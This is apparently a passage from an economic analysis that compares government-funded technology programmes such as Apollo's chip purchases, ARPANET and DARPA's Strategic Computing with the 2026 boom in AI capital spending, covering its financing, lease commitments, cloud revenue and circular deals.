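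Some histories credit Apollo with launching the chip industry, and others credit Minuteman. Apollo was the largest customer for chips until 1965, when Minuteman II overtook it, according to *1962*, an entry in the Computer History Museum's timeline of the industry.

### How chips found other buyers

In early 1962 the MIT laboratory designing the Apollo computer paid $43.50 each for its first 100 Fairchild chips. By 1965 Fairchild was selling a simple chip with two logic gates for 99 cents. RF Cafe's *Integrated Circuit Industry*, which reproduces a magazine article from that year, shows a forecast that the average price would fall from $20 in 1963 to $1 in 1970.

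Much of the fall came from practice. Mowery cites an estimate that the cost of making one of these early devices fell by 20% to 30% each time the total number ever made doubled. At 25%, a chip that cost $20 at the start would cost about $1.13 after ten doublings, when the industry had made about a thousand times as many. Early orders mattered most because the first doublings are the easiest to reach. An order for 1,000 chips doubles the total of a firm that has made 1,000, but adds only 0.1% to the total of a firm that has made a million.

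Apollo also forced Fairchild to solve a production problem. In 1963 the company could not keep up with orders because too many of its chips were defective. A technician, Ed Porter, suggested growing a special layer of silicon on each wafer, and the proportion of working chips rose more than 25-fold.

Computer makers then began to buy chips. The start-up Scientific Data Systems shipped the first commercial computer with chips in 1964, and Burroughs planned to buy 20 million for a new series of mainframes. IBM followed in 1969. By then computer makers were buying 44% of all chips, more than the government. In 1964 Noyce had thought military and space customers might still be buying 55% of chips in 1970.

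The government kept buying chips, doubling its purchases from $57 million in 1965 to $115 million in 1968, but other customers' purchases grew about ninefold. The leading chipmakers were soon too busy to take much interest in Apollo's exacting orders, so Philco-Ford, a weaker competitor, made most of the 800,000 chips for the second version of Apollo's computer. By the time the Moon programme shrank, the industry no longer depended on it.

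### From ARPANET to the commercial internet

ARPANET was a computer network that the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) started in 1969 to connect the researchers it funded. It broke messages into small packets that could travel separately and share the same lines. Companies sold equipment for networks of this kind, but nobody could buy a connection to the internet until commercial service began in 1989. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, told Defense Media Network that before then only people sponsored by government research agencies could use it.

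In the 1980s the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, built NSFNET, a faster network that replaced ARPANET, which closed in 1990. The foundation's rules kept most commercial traffic off its main lines, so businesses that wanted to use the internet needed private networks, and new companies built them. The foundation later relaxed its rules. In April 1995, after spending about $200 million on NSFNET, it shut down its main network and left the traffic to private carriers.

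Paying customers thus had about six years to establish themselves before the government left, but the outcome was still hard to foresee. In 1992 Klee Dienes, who helped run MIT's web server as a student, demonstrated the university's internet research to Al Gore, a senator who wanted more federal money for the network. He told Haddad that the internet "really wasn't a sure thing" at the time.

### Strategic Computing

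DARPA began the Strategic Computing programme in 1983 to produce machines that could see, understand speech and reason. Over the next ten years, DARPA spent more than $1 billion on it (Salisbury, 2020, *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*). The programme was planned as a pyramid, with better chips and faster computers at the bottom and machine intelligence at the top. Congress insisted on concrete objectives, so DARPA tied the research to three military products: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help commanders manage battles.

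All three depended on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, such as "if the patient has this symptom and that test result, suspect this infection". A few had worked well on narrow problems. But MYCIN, a 1970s medical system, had taken 20 person-years to produce 475 rules, and DARPA wanted systems with 30,000. At that pace, each would have taken about 1,260 person-years. DARPA hired IntelliCorp and Teknowledge to develop general tools that would make the work much faster.

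*ARPA and SCI*, Roland and Shiman's 2002 review of the programme's history, reports that the faster hardware arrived but the expert systems could not use it. The number of rule combinations grew too quickly, and nobody found a practical way to write down everything a specialist knows. Programs that interpreted images had a similar weakness. Researchers could not adapt a system for steering a vehicle to work in a factory.

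Money was also short. Congress cut DARPA's budget by $47.5 million at the end of 1985, and the deficit law that hurt fusion cut the Pentagon's budget further. Reagan exempted the Strategic Defense Initiative from those cuts, which left less for everything else. DARPA stopped mentioning Strategic Computing in its reports and testimony to Congress after 1988, and by 1990 it had dropped the programme's AI goals. A new high-performance computing programme replaced Strategic Computing.

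Some of the work found users. Speech recognition and language software moved into commercial products, and parallel computing, which uses many processors at once, became a lasting field. Roland and Shiman report that DART, a program that planned military transport for the 1991 Gulf War, saved the Pentagon more than Strategic Computing had cost. DARPA's director, who was not a neutral judge, went further and claimed that DART repaid thirty years of the agency's AI spending within months.

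### The Fifth Generation and the expert-systems market

DARPA had won support for Strategic Computing partly by warning Congress about Japan. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that would reason from stored facts and understand ordinary language. The ministry spent about $400 million, and the project's researchers built working machines with hundreds of processors and the software to run them. But the machines needed special hardware and an unusual style of programming, while ordinary computers were becoming faster and cheaper every year. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners, and Japanese computer makers showed little interest in selling the machines. Most Western assessments call the project a failure, or at least a poor return on the money, according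 to *ARPA and SCI*.

Expert systems are a more awkward case because they did have private customers. Many companies bought them in the mid-1980s, often with expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one to put together customers' orders. In 1987 the market for Lisp machines collapsed because cheaper general-purpose computers could run the same software. Companies also found large sets of rules difficult and costly to keep up to date. Some narrow systems remained useful, and in 1994 the US Department of Commerce estimated worldwide sales of AI systems at about $900 million, well short of what enthusiasts had expected.

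Customers were buying before the sponsor left, but many did not buy again. Early sales are therefore a weak sign of lasting demand if most of them are experiments. Computer makers bought more chips each year as prices fell, while buyers of expert systems faced rising costs as their systems grew.

### Outside customers in the four main cases

| Programme | When the sponsor pulled back | Who else was ready to pay | What happened next |
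|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | From fiscal 1966 | Nobody, for Moon landings | No crew has landed since 1972 |
| Supersonic airliner | 1971 | Airlines had reserved 122 aircraft, but nobody would finance the development | Ended before a prototype flew |
| Magnetic fusion | From 1978, after inflation | Nobody; companies wanted to see a prototype first | A smaller research programme; private investors came decades later |
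| Missile defence | Growth stopped in 1988 and the original goal went in 1993 | Nobody, for weapons in space | The Pentagon dropped the space weapons but kept buying interceptors on land and at sea |

None of the four had outside customers who could replace the government's money. Missile defence still survived, so a technology can evidently last without private buyers as long as one government keeps paying.

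The Apollo row also omits that the programme's chips found a market, although its Moon landings did not. A company could buy a few chips to see whether they worked, but Moon landings could not be bought in small amounts. Fusion has the same difficulty, because a fusion plant that is too small does not work.

### Other explanations

A fading threat may explain when a government stops funding a technology, but it cannot explain why chips prospered afterwards and lunar spacecraft did not. Apollo and the Strategic Defense Initiative fit this pattern, and fusion similarly lost funding when oil became cheap. The American supersonic airliner does not fit, because its rival Concorde was already flying when Congress cancelled it. Neither does Strategic Computing, which faded while the Japanese project was still under way.

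Technical failure is a stronger explanation for expert systems and for laser weapons in space. It does not explain Apollo, which met its goal, and it is doubtful for fusion, whose machines were improving while their budget fell. Because people rarely buy things that do not work, some of what looks like the effect of customers may be the effect of a good product. Apollo and Concorde are the best evidence that customers matter separately, since both worked and neither found a market that could cover its cost.

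Legislators may also have had better uses for the money. They said so about Apollo and the supersonic airliner, which were both large and easy to attack. They never voted on chips separately, because the government bought chips inside missiles and spacecraft. From 1962 to 1968 it spent about $400 million on them in total, less than 8% of NASA's budget for 1965 alone. Chips may have fared better partly because they were cheap and inconspicuous.

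These comparisons are weaker because chips, the internet and the four main programmes were all chosen for how they turned out. A fair sample would include forgotten state-funded technologies, some of which must have failed despite having private customers.

Private demand is also easier to recognize in hindsight. At the time, the direction of sales and prices would have been a better guide than the government's share of purchases at any one moment. In 1964 the government was buying 85% of all chips, and an observer might reasonably have concluded that the industry depended on Cold War spending, but private purchases were rising from almost nothing while prices fell fast. In 1985 the same observer might have wrongly thought that expert systems had found their market.

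### Does the state create markets?

The economist Mariana Mazzucato argues that this view gives governments too little credit. In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), she says that they do more than correct the failures of private markets. They also take early risks that investors avoid, creating markets that would not otherwise exist. Her best-known example is the iPhone, which relies on the internet, satellite navigation and other technologies that grew out of public funding.

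The history of chips gives her argument a good deal of support. Mowery thinks the prospect of large military orders worked rather like a prize, which persuaded Texas Instruments to spend its own money on Kilby's invention. The military also required a second manufacturer for each chip it bought, so that one firm's troubles could not delay a weapon, and companies therefore had to share their designs and some of their methods with competitors. A 1956 antitrust settlement had already led AT&T, whose laboratory invented the transistor, to license its patents at nominal rates to anyone who asked. As a result, later customers could choose among many suppliers.

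Critics such as Alberto Mingardi, who runs a free-market think tank in Italy, reply that the officials were mostly buying weapons and had no plan for the consumer products that followed. *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996* (Langlois and Steinmueller, 1999) gives this reply some support. It found that the armed services' own projects to shrink electronics all failed, while Kilby and Noyce succeeded without government support. In 1959 the government gave 78% of its semiconductor research money to established firms, which made only 37% of sales. Its purchasing favoured them much less, and new firms won 69% of sales to the military.

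Both sides can point to the same industry because the government was a poor judge of which technology would work but a very useful customer once somebody had made it work. Langlois and Steinmueller think that without military money American firms would probably have developed at much the same pace as European and Japanese firms, which concentrated on parts for radios and other consumer goods.

American companies' share of world chip sales fell from 74% in 1978 to 45% in 1989, when Japanese firms, with very little military demand at home, had 47%. The Pentagon's influence over chipmakers had also faded. In 1980 it started a programme to develop very fast chips for weapons, at a planned cost of a little over $200 million. The programme took ten years, cost nearly $900 million and, in Mowery's judgement, failed to meet its objectives, because by then chipmakers were designing mainly for commercial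 customers.

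## How large is AI capital spending, and who pays for it?

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent more than $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, roughly 2.3% of US GDP. That is about three times NASA's share of GDP at its peak. Until recently the four companies paid for most of their capex with cash from their existing businesses. That cash no longer covers capex at three of them, and bond buyers, private lenders and landlords are supplying more of the money.

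### What the companies are spending

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital spending that the four companies report each quarter. The third-quarter total was 22% higher than the second quarter's and 84% higher than a year earlier. The table gives amounts in billions of dollars.

| Company | Spent, third quarter of 2026 | Forecast for 2026, as of January | Forecast for 2026, as of October |
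|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | over 45 | 140 or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | over 210 | 640 or more | 720–740 |

The four companies had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, so their forecasts imply at least another $200 billion in the last three months of the year. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers were late delivering data-centre capacity.

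Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly", but neither gave a figure. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion that year.

TrendForce, a market research firm, uses a longer list that adds Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. It forecasts that the nine companies will spend $957 billion in 2026, up 106%, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. If TrendForce defines capex as the companies do, the five added firms account for about $220 billion of the 2026 total. Spending would grow more slowly in 2027, by 60%, but the dollar increase would be larger, at about $570 billion compared with $490 billion in 2026. Neither list includes the developers who build data centres and rent them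 to these companies.

### AI spending as a share of the economy

The middle of the four companies' spending forecast, $730 billion, is about 2.3% of US GDP in 2026, which is roughly $32 trillion. Spending on each of three government programmes was a much smaller share of GDP, even in its peak year.

| Spending | Year | Amount ($bn) | US GDP ($bn) | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic fusion | 1977 | 0.31 | 2,080 | 0.015% |
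| Strategic Defense Initiative | 1992 | 4.1 | 6,520 | 0.06% |
| All of NASA | 1966 | 5.9 | 815 | 0.73% |
| Four AI companies | 2026 | 730 | 32,000 | 2.3% |

AI spending as a share of GDP is about three times NASA's or nearly six times Apollo's. Levin and Maas put Apollo at about 0.4% of GDP at its peak. NASA's share was larger because it also paid for science and other work.

Dividing several years of spending by one year's GDP causes bigger errors. The Manhattan Project had cost $2.2 billion by 1946, almost 1% of 1945 GDP, but it took only about 0.4% of GDP in its peak year. The same method would put Apollo's total cost of $25.8 billion at 3.2% of 1966 GDP, making the Moon programme look bigger than the AI boom.

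Some of the companies' capex has little to do with AI. Amazon's total includes its warehouses and delivery network. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter, or 65%. (Fitzgerald puts the share at over 73%, which does not match his own two figures.) If the 65% share holds all year, about $77 billion of Amazon's $220 billion will be spent outside AWS. Some of what AWS builds also serves ordinary cloud customers.

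The companies also build abroad, while the comparison uses American GDP. Epoch AI, a research group, assumes that about 70% of hyperscaler capex is in the United States, though it uses this rough figure only to estimate spending on networking equipment. Subtracting Amazon's $77 billion from the $730 billion leaves $653 billion, and 70% of that is $457 billion, or 1.4% of GDP. This cautious estimate is still about twice NASA's peak share and more than three times Apollo's. It is probably too low for the whole industry, because it leaves out Oracle, the AI developers and everyone who builds data centres to rent out.

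*America's $1T AI Gamble* (2026), from the economics newsletter Apricitas, uses a much broader measure and puts American investment in data centres, computers and software at about $1 trillion, or 3.5% of GDP. But software makes up more than $750 billion of that, and much of it would exist without AI. Data-centre buildings and computers alone came to just over $310 billion a year, or about 1% of GDP, when the newsletter appeared in early 2026. Many of the computers are imported, so buying them adds to production in Taiwan, Mexico and Malaysia. Net of imports, AI investment contributed only 0.3 percentage points of the 4.4% annualised growth in US GDP in the third quarter of 2025.

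Private booms are a closer comparison for AI spending than government programmes. Slok (2026), chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, compares hyperscaler capex with spending on telecoms networks and housing in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*. Telecoms spending peaked at 1.2% of GDP in 2000, and housing spending peaked at 6.6% in 2005. Hyperscaler capex was 1.4% of GDP in 2025, and analysts expect it to reach 3.1% in 2027, well above the telecoms peak but less than half the housing peak.

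AI capital spending is more unusual for its speed of growth than for its size. It rises from 1.4% to 3.1% of GDP in two years, though half of that increase is still a forecast. The increase averages about 0.85 percentage points a year, compared with 0.5 for housing in its fastest phase and 0.15 for telecoms. NASA's budget rose from 0.17% of GDP in fiscal 1961 to 0.71% in fiscal 1965, or about 0.13 points a year.

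### From spare cash to borrowed money

Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' free cash flow fell from $209 billion in the twelve months to September 2025 to $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. It was still $151 billion in the twelve months to June 2026. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more than their operations brought in.

Alphabet's capital spending was $51.4 billion, $9.1 billion more than its operations brought in. Part of the gap was temporary, because the company was building up a stock of AI chips to sell and paying a fine to the European Commission.

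The squeeze has barely shown up in profits. Alphabet bought roughly $33 billion of servers and networking equipment in the quarter, about 65% of its infrastructure spending. It expects the equipment to last about six years, so the purchase will reduce profit by only about $1.4 billion in each of the next 24 quarters.

These companies still earn a great deal and could return to spending less than they earn by building less, so negative free cash flow does not mean that they are in trouble. Amazon's management told investors, "We can fund this plan." But the companies now need lenders or shareholders to agree with their plans, something they mostly did not need before.

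Many lenders have so far agreed to finance AI investment. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Federal Reserve estimates that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Such borrowing rose from less than 6% of new investment-grade debt (debt that rating agencies consider relatively safe) from companies outside finance in 2023 to about 31% in 2026.

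The Bank of England has a much lower figure. It expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, about 8% of investment-grade corporate bond issuance worldwide, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The two central banks' figures aren't directly comparable, because the Fed also counts borrowing by other companies, such as data-centre operators, and compares the total with a narrower market that excludes banks.

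Smaller companies with weaker credit also borrow to build data centres. A developer can sign a large technology company as a tenant and use the lease to get a construction loan. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private credit funds hold the riskier parts of this debt, so some of the money for AI comes from life insurance policyholders. The Fed found that the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers, private credit funds and electricity companies.

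AI developers without a large older business depend more on selling shares. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each for about $81 billion. The Associated Press called it the largest initial public offering on record (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). The shares rose 17% that day, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, and the offering covered only about a twentieth of its shares. The four big companies spend $81 billion in about five weeks at their third-quarter rate. Two of them, Amazon and Alphabet, own stakes in Anthropic. They also rent computing power to it, so some of the new shareholders' money will reach them as revenue.

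### A lease that has not begun

Meta financed Hyperion, its data centre in Louisiana, through a joint venture, so it did not borrow the money itself. The investment firm Blue Owl Capital took 80% of the venture, which funded the $27 billion project with A+ rated bonds paying 6.58% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). Because Blue Owl owns most of the venture, Meta's balance sheet does not show the full debt.

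Meta has a similar arrangement in Texas. It has agreed to provide 20%, or about $8 billion, of the $41 billion that the Texas and Louisiana projects are expected to cost. It has also agreed to pay rent on the Texas site from 2028 and the Louisiana site from 2029.

Under American accounting rules, a company records a lease as a liability only once it can use the building. Suppose a company signs a 15-year lease on a data centre in 2026, starting in 2029, at $2 billion a year. It has promised to pay $30 billion. Its 2026 balance sheet includes none of this, though the notes to its accounts should mention the commitment. In 2029 it records the rent at its present value, the sum that would cover every payment if it earned interest in the meantime. With interest at 6%, that is about $19 billion. The owner can start borrowing against the promised rent as soon as the company signs.

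Meta also gave a residual value guarantee on the Louisiana site, which means it may have to pay if the buildings are worth less than an agreed amount when its lease ends. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Meta's explanation that it has recorded no liability for such payments because they "are not probable". A tenant can normally leave the risk of an unwanted building with its landlord, but the guarantee returns part of that risk to Meta.

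### Three counts of the promises

In November 2026 three central banks published estimates of what the largest technology companies have promised to pay.

| | Federal Reserve | European Central Bank (ECB) | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Over $3 trillion | Over $4 trillion | Slightly over $4 trillion |
| Companies | Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle | The same seven and Anthropic | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, SpaceX |
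| Debt already on the balance sheet | Excluded | Excluded | Included |

*Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) lists the companies in the Bank of England's count. According to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026), the Bank added leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities to the debt the companies had already issued. The Fed counted leases that have not begun, guarantees, and take-or-pay contracts, which oblige a buyer to pay for an agreed amount even if the buyer doesn't use it.

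Debt explains much of the difference between the Fed's and the Bank of England's totals. Fed governor Michael Barr expects the seven companies' recorded debt to exceed $800 billion by the end of the year, and adding that to the Fed's total would bring it close to $4 trillion. This comparison is only rough, because the Bank of England leaves out the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom and includes SpaceX.

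The ECB's higher figure is harder to explain. It adds only Anthropic to the Fed's list, but it also uses a different method. A total that includes both a customer and its suppliers can count the same data centre twice. For example, Amazon may have promised to buy the chips for a data centre, while Anthropic has promised to rent the computing power they provide.

All three totals are large partly because of how the central banks add them up. The Fed counts payments at face value even if they are due decades from now, like the $30 billion of rent in the example above, and warns that the result is "not directly comparable" with debt. The totals also overlap with future capex. When a company receives chips it has already promised to buy, the commitment becomes capex, so adding the $3 trillion to next year's capex forecast would count some chips twice.

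Cape Fear Advisors, a consultancy, tried to rebuild the Fed's total from the seven companies' filings and arrived at $3.18 trillion. This consisted of $1.14 trillion in leases that had not begun, $1.93 trillion in purchase and supply contracts, and $115 billion (about 4%) in guarantees for other companies. Apart from the guarantees, most of the total was the companies' own rent and orders, such as $329 billion of future leases at Microsoft and $279 billion of supply contracts at Nvidia.

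The Fed's figure is therefore less alarming than $3 trillion of hidden debt would be, although the companies still have to pay for what they ordered. Guarantees are also growing quickly. In August Nvidia promised up to $105 billion to support a data-centre campus in Ohio if the tenant failed to pay, which would nearly double the total.

Alphabet's commitments appear to be growing faster than its spending. Cape Fear Advisors found $707 billion of supply, energy and content contracts in the company's filing nearest the end of June. Three months later, Alphabet reported $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its expected capex for 2026. If the two figures cover the same kinds of contract, its commitments grew by over $200 billion in one quarter, about as much as it plans to spend on capex in all of 2026.

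### One payer and many

Apollo had one payer, and its commitments could not greatly exceed its annual appropriations. When NASA entered 1966, its unspent authority equaled roughly half a year's spending. The Fed's $3 trillion figure for AI commitments equals more than four years of capital spending by the four biggest companies at their 2026 rate. The comparison is loose because the $3 trillion includes some electricity and rent and covers more companies, but the difference is very large.

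Binding commitments limit how quickly a company can stop spending. It can cancel a data centre that is still only planned, but once it has signed a 15-year lease, it must keep paying or negotiate a way out. The Concorde treaty similarly made it hard for Britain to withdraw.

Many companies and lenders fund AI, so no single vote can end the spending the way Congress ended funding for the American supersonic airliner. If Meta cuts its plans, Amazon may still expand, and a developer that cannot sell bonds may be able to borrow from a private lender at a higher rate. AI spending is therefore harder to stop than a government appropriation, at least while its funders disagree about AI's prospects.

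However, these many payers are not fully independent of one another. A developer's bonds, an insurer's investment and a chipmaker's guarantee may all depend on one tenant's rent, so all three companies would suffer if the tenant stopped paying. By contrast, when NASA's budget fell, its contractors lost future work, but the Treasury still paid them for what they had delivered. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Barr similarly worries about a sudden loss of confidence, because investors would find it "hard to know where risk resides".

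## Does revenue sustain AI investment?

Revenue sustains part of AI investment. Sales at the three largest clouds grew by more than half in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and customers seem to want more computing power than the companies can install. But the four biggest spenders put more than $210 billion into capital expenditure that quarter, nearly twice the three clouds' sales. The investment will be profitable only if sales keep growing for years while the equipment still works. Of the two leading AI developers, Anthropic came close to breaking even on its operations in the third quarter, while OpenAI's loss was larger than its revenue.

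### What the clouds earned

Cloud providers rent out computing power, storage and software, and AI developers are among their largest customers. Amazon (2026) reported AWS's results. Xinhua reported the sales of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, in *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026), and those of Google Cloud in *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

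| Cloud | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 ($bn) | Growth in a year | Operating profit ($bn) | Operating margin | Margin a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 46.0 | 39% | 17.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Azure | 33.2 | 48% | Not reported separately | | |
| Google Cloud | 30.7 | 103% | 11.1 | 36% | 24% |
| Total | 109.9 | 56% | | | |

Growth is also speeding up. AWS grew 37% in the second quarter, and Google Cloud grew 82% (Pichai 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Together the three clouds took in about $39 billion more than in the same quarter of 2025, or $157 billion at a yearly rate.

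Only some cloud revenue comes from AI, though Amazon told investors that customers who spend more on AI tend to buy more ordinary computing and storage too. AI also brings in revenue outside the cloud business. Meta sells no cloud services on a comparable scale and expects to earn back its investment mainly through its own products, and Alphabet credits AI with the fastest growth in search queries in five years. Any estimate of AI revenue therefore depends on which of these sources it includes.

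### What Anthropic and OpenAI earned

Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile that draws on the company's share-sale filing. Its annualised revenue was about $80 billion at the end of October, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025.

In the third quarter, the company had an operating loss of $567 million, about 3% of revenue. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of that came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, which used no cash. Over the first nine months, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

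Fortune reported in December 2026, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had barely changed in two months. OpenAI describes its revenue as "rapidly growing". The Next Web reported in November that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. On those figures, revenue covered a little under half of its nearly $21 billion in adjusted operating costs.

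The two companies' revenues are hard to compare because they count sales through cloud partners differently. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, which keeps $20 and leaves the developer $80. The developer reports $100 of revenue and $20 of expense if it counts the sale in full, or $80 of revenue if it counts the sale net.

Anthropic counts such sales in full and OpenAI counts some of them net, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). The accounting rule depends on which company controls the sale and is responsible for delivering the service, so two firms with similar businesses can reach different answers. Axios cites an estimate that net counting would cut Anthropic's total by 6% to 10%, from $80 billion to between $72 billion and $75 billion.

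The effect on OpenAI appears to be much larger. A figure of $70 billion circulated widely in September, but sources later said it had been adjusted upward to count partner sales in full. So Anthropic leads by about $30 billion under the companies' own methods, but by only about $10 billion if both count partner sales in full.

Adding the developers' revenue to the cloud providers' also counts some money twice. Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of third-quarter revenue on computing and infrastructure, and a cloud provider that supplies the computing reports that money as its own revenue.

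### What a year of capex has to earn

Depreciation, the yearly charge that spreads the cost of equipment over its expected life, depends heavily on how long companies expect servers to last.

The four big companies expect to spend about $730 billion on capex in 2026. If they divide it the way Alphabet divides its AI infrastructure spending, 65% ($474.5 billion) would go to servers and networking equipment and 35% ($255.5 billion) to data centres. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years and its data centres seven to forty, so we assume twenty years for the data centres.

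To estimate the required revenue from depreciation, suppose the companies want an operating margin of 35%, close to what AWS and Google Cloud report, and that electricity, staff and other running costs take 25% of revenue. That leaves 40% of revenue to cover depreciation.

| Life of servers | Yearly depreciation on servers ($bn) | On buildings ($bn) | Total ($bn) | Revenue needed each year ($bn) |
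|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | 79 | 13 | 92 | 230 |
| Four years | 119 | 13 | 131 | 329 |
| Three years | 158 | 13 | 171 | 427 |

The running costs are a guess. If they were 35% of revenue, the revenue needed would be about $306 billion with servers that last six years and $570 billion with servers that last three.

Even the lowest figure in the table is well above Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualized revenue of $130 billion, and above the $157 billion that the three clouds have added in a year. But much of the equipment bought in 2026 is not running yet, so it could not have earned anything.

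Comparing revenue with the previous year's spending is a fairer test. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), puts the 2025 capex of Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft at $288 billion, counting Microsoft's fiscal year to June. On the same assumptions, that spending needs $91 billion a year of new revenue if servers last six years and $169 billion if they last three. The clouds' extra $157 billion of revenue is well above the first figure and slightly below the second. The result is rough, because the capex includes Amazon's warehouses, which makes the test too hard, and the revenue includes growth in ordinary cloud business, which makes it too easy. Still, it suggests that the 2025 spending is mostly paying for itself.

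The harder problem is that each year's capex adds to the depreciation from earlier years. If the four companies spent $730 billion every year, yearly depreciation would reach $276 billion in the third year with six-year servers and $513 billion with three-year ones. By the sixth year it would be $551 billion on either assumption, because a longer life delays the charge without reducing it. Covering that at the same margins would take about $1.4 trillion of revenue a year, roughly three times what the three clouds take in now. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS alone to become a trillion-dollar business within five to ten years, and capex on this scale requires growth like that.

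### Circular financing

Some of the revenue in these accounts comes from customers whom the seller has helped to pay. This is circular financing, and an invented example shows how it works:

1. A chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer and receives shares in return.
2. The developer spends the $10 billion on renting computing power from a cloud company.
3. The cloud company spends $8 billion of that on the chipmaker's chips.

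The chipmaker reports $8 billion of sales and the cloud company reports $10 billion, although nobody outside the circle has bought anything yet. The chipmaker's investment does not count as an expense, because the chipmaker now owns shares in the developer. If new investors later value the developer more highly, the chipmaker can also report a gain on those shares.

The chips and data centres in such a deal are real. If the developer finds paying customers, the chipmaker has given a promising buyer a head start. If it finds none, the chipmaker loses both the value of its shares in the developer and the developer's future orders.

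The European Central Bank warned in November, Lichtenberg reported, that these deals inflate the revenue that both the chipmaker and the cloud company expect, because their own financing creates part of the demand. Nvidia owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121 billion on hosting from Google, one of its shareholders. Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI and Oracle, each a supplier to Amazon, a rival or both, were among the customers that signed new AWS agreements in the third quarter.

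Gains and losses on these stakes also change net income, so operating income is a better guide to whether customers are paying. Amazon's operating income rose 61% in the third quarter, yet its net income fell slightly, mostly because the 2025 figure had included $9.5 billion of gains on its Anthropic investment. Alphabet's operating income rose 30%, but its net income fell 24% after an $8.7 billion loss on its shareholdings.

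Circular money probably explains only a small part of the cloud providers' current sales. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. Even if all of it had gone to the three big cloud providers, it would have been 9% of their revenue and at most a quarter of their growth over the year. Anthropic's customers also paid it more than enough to cover that spending. OpenAI is a clearer case, since investors or lenders have to cover about half of what it spends.

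The effect on future sales could be much greater. Microsoft's earnings release, *FY27 Q1*, reports a backlog of $677 billion in contracts with business customers that it has yet to fulfil, 73% more than a year earlier. Microsoft will collect that money only if its customers can pay, and an AI developer that loses money can pay only if investors keep funding it.

### When AI gets cheaper

Customers pay for most AI models by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Anthropic estimated that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, about a tenth less than it would have risen without the cuts.

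Whether cheaper AI helps or hurts investors depends on how much more of it people buy. Suppose a developer charges $1 for a task, and better software lets it do the task with a quarter of the computing and charge 25 cents. If customers order four times as many tasks, revenue and the need for chips stay the same. Both fall by 25% if customers order three times as many, and rise by 50% if they order six times as many.

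Early evidence suggests that usage is growing faster than prices are falling. Amazon said that the number of tokens its Bedrock service handled had grown nearly 17-fold in a year, while Fortune 500 companies' spending on Bedrock had grown nearly sevenfold. The token figure covers all customers, so the comparison is only a rough indication of the trend, but if both figures covered the same customers, the average price per token would have fallen by about 60%.

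Price cuts forced by competition hurt developers more than cuts made possible by efficiency. A developer that halves its price to keep a customer still needs the same computing for each task, so its margin shrinks even if its chip supplier does well. Chinese companies such as Moonshot publish models that customers can adapt and run through other providers, which makes it harder for Anthropic or OpenAI to keep prices up.

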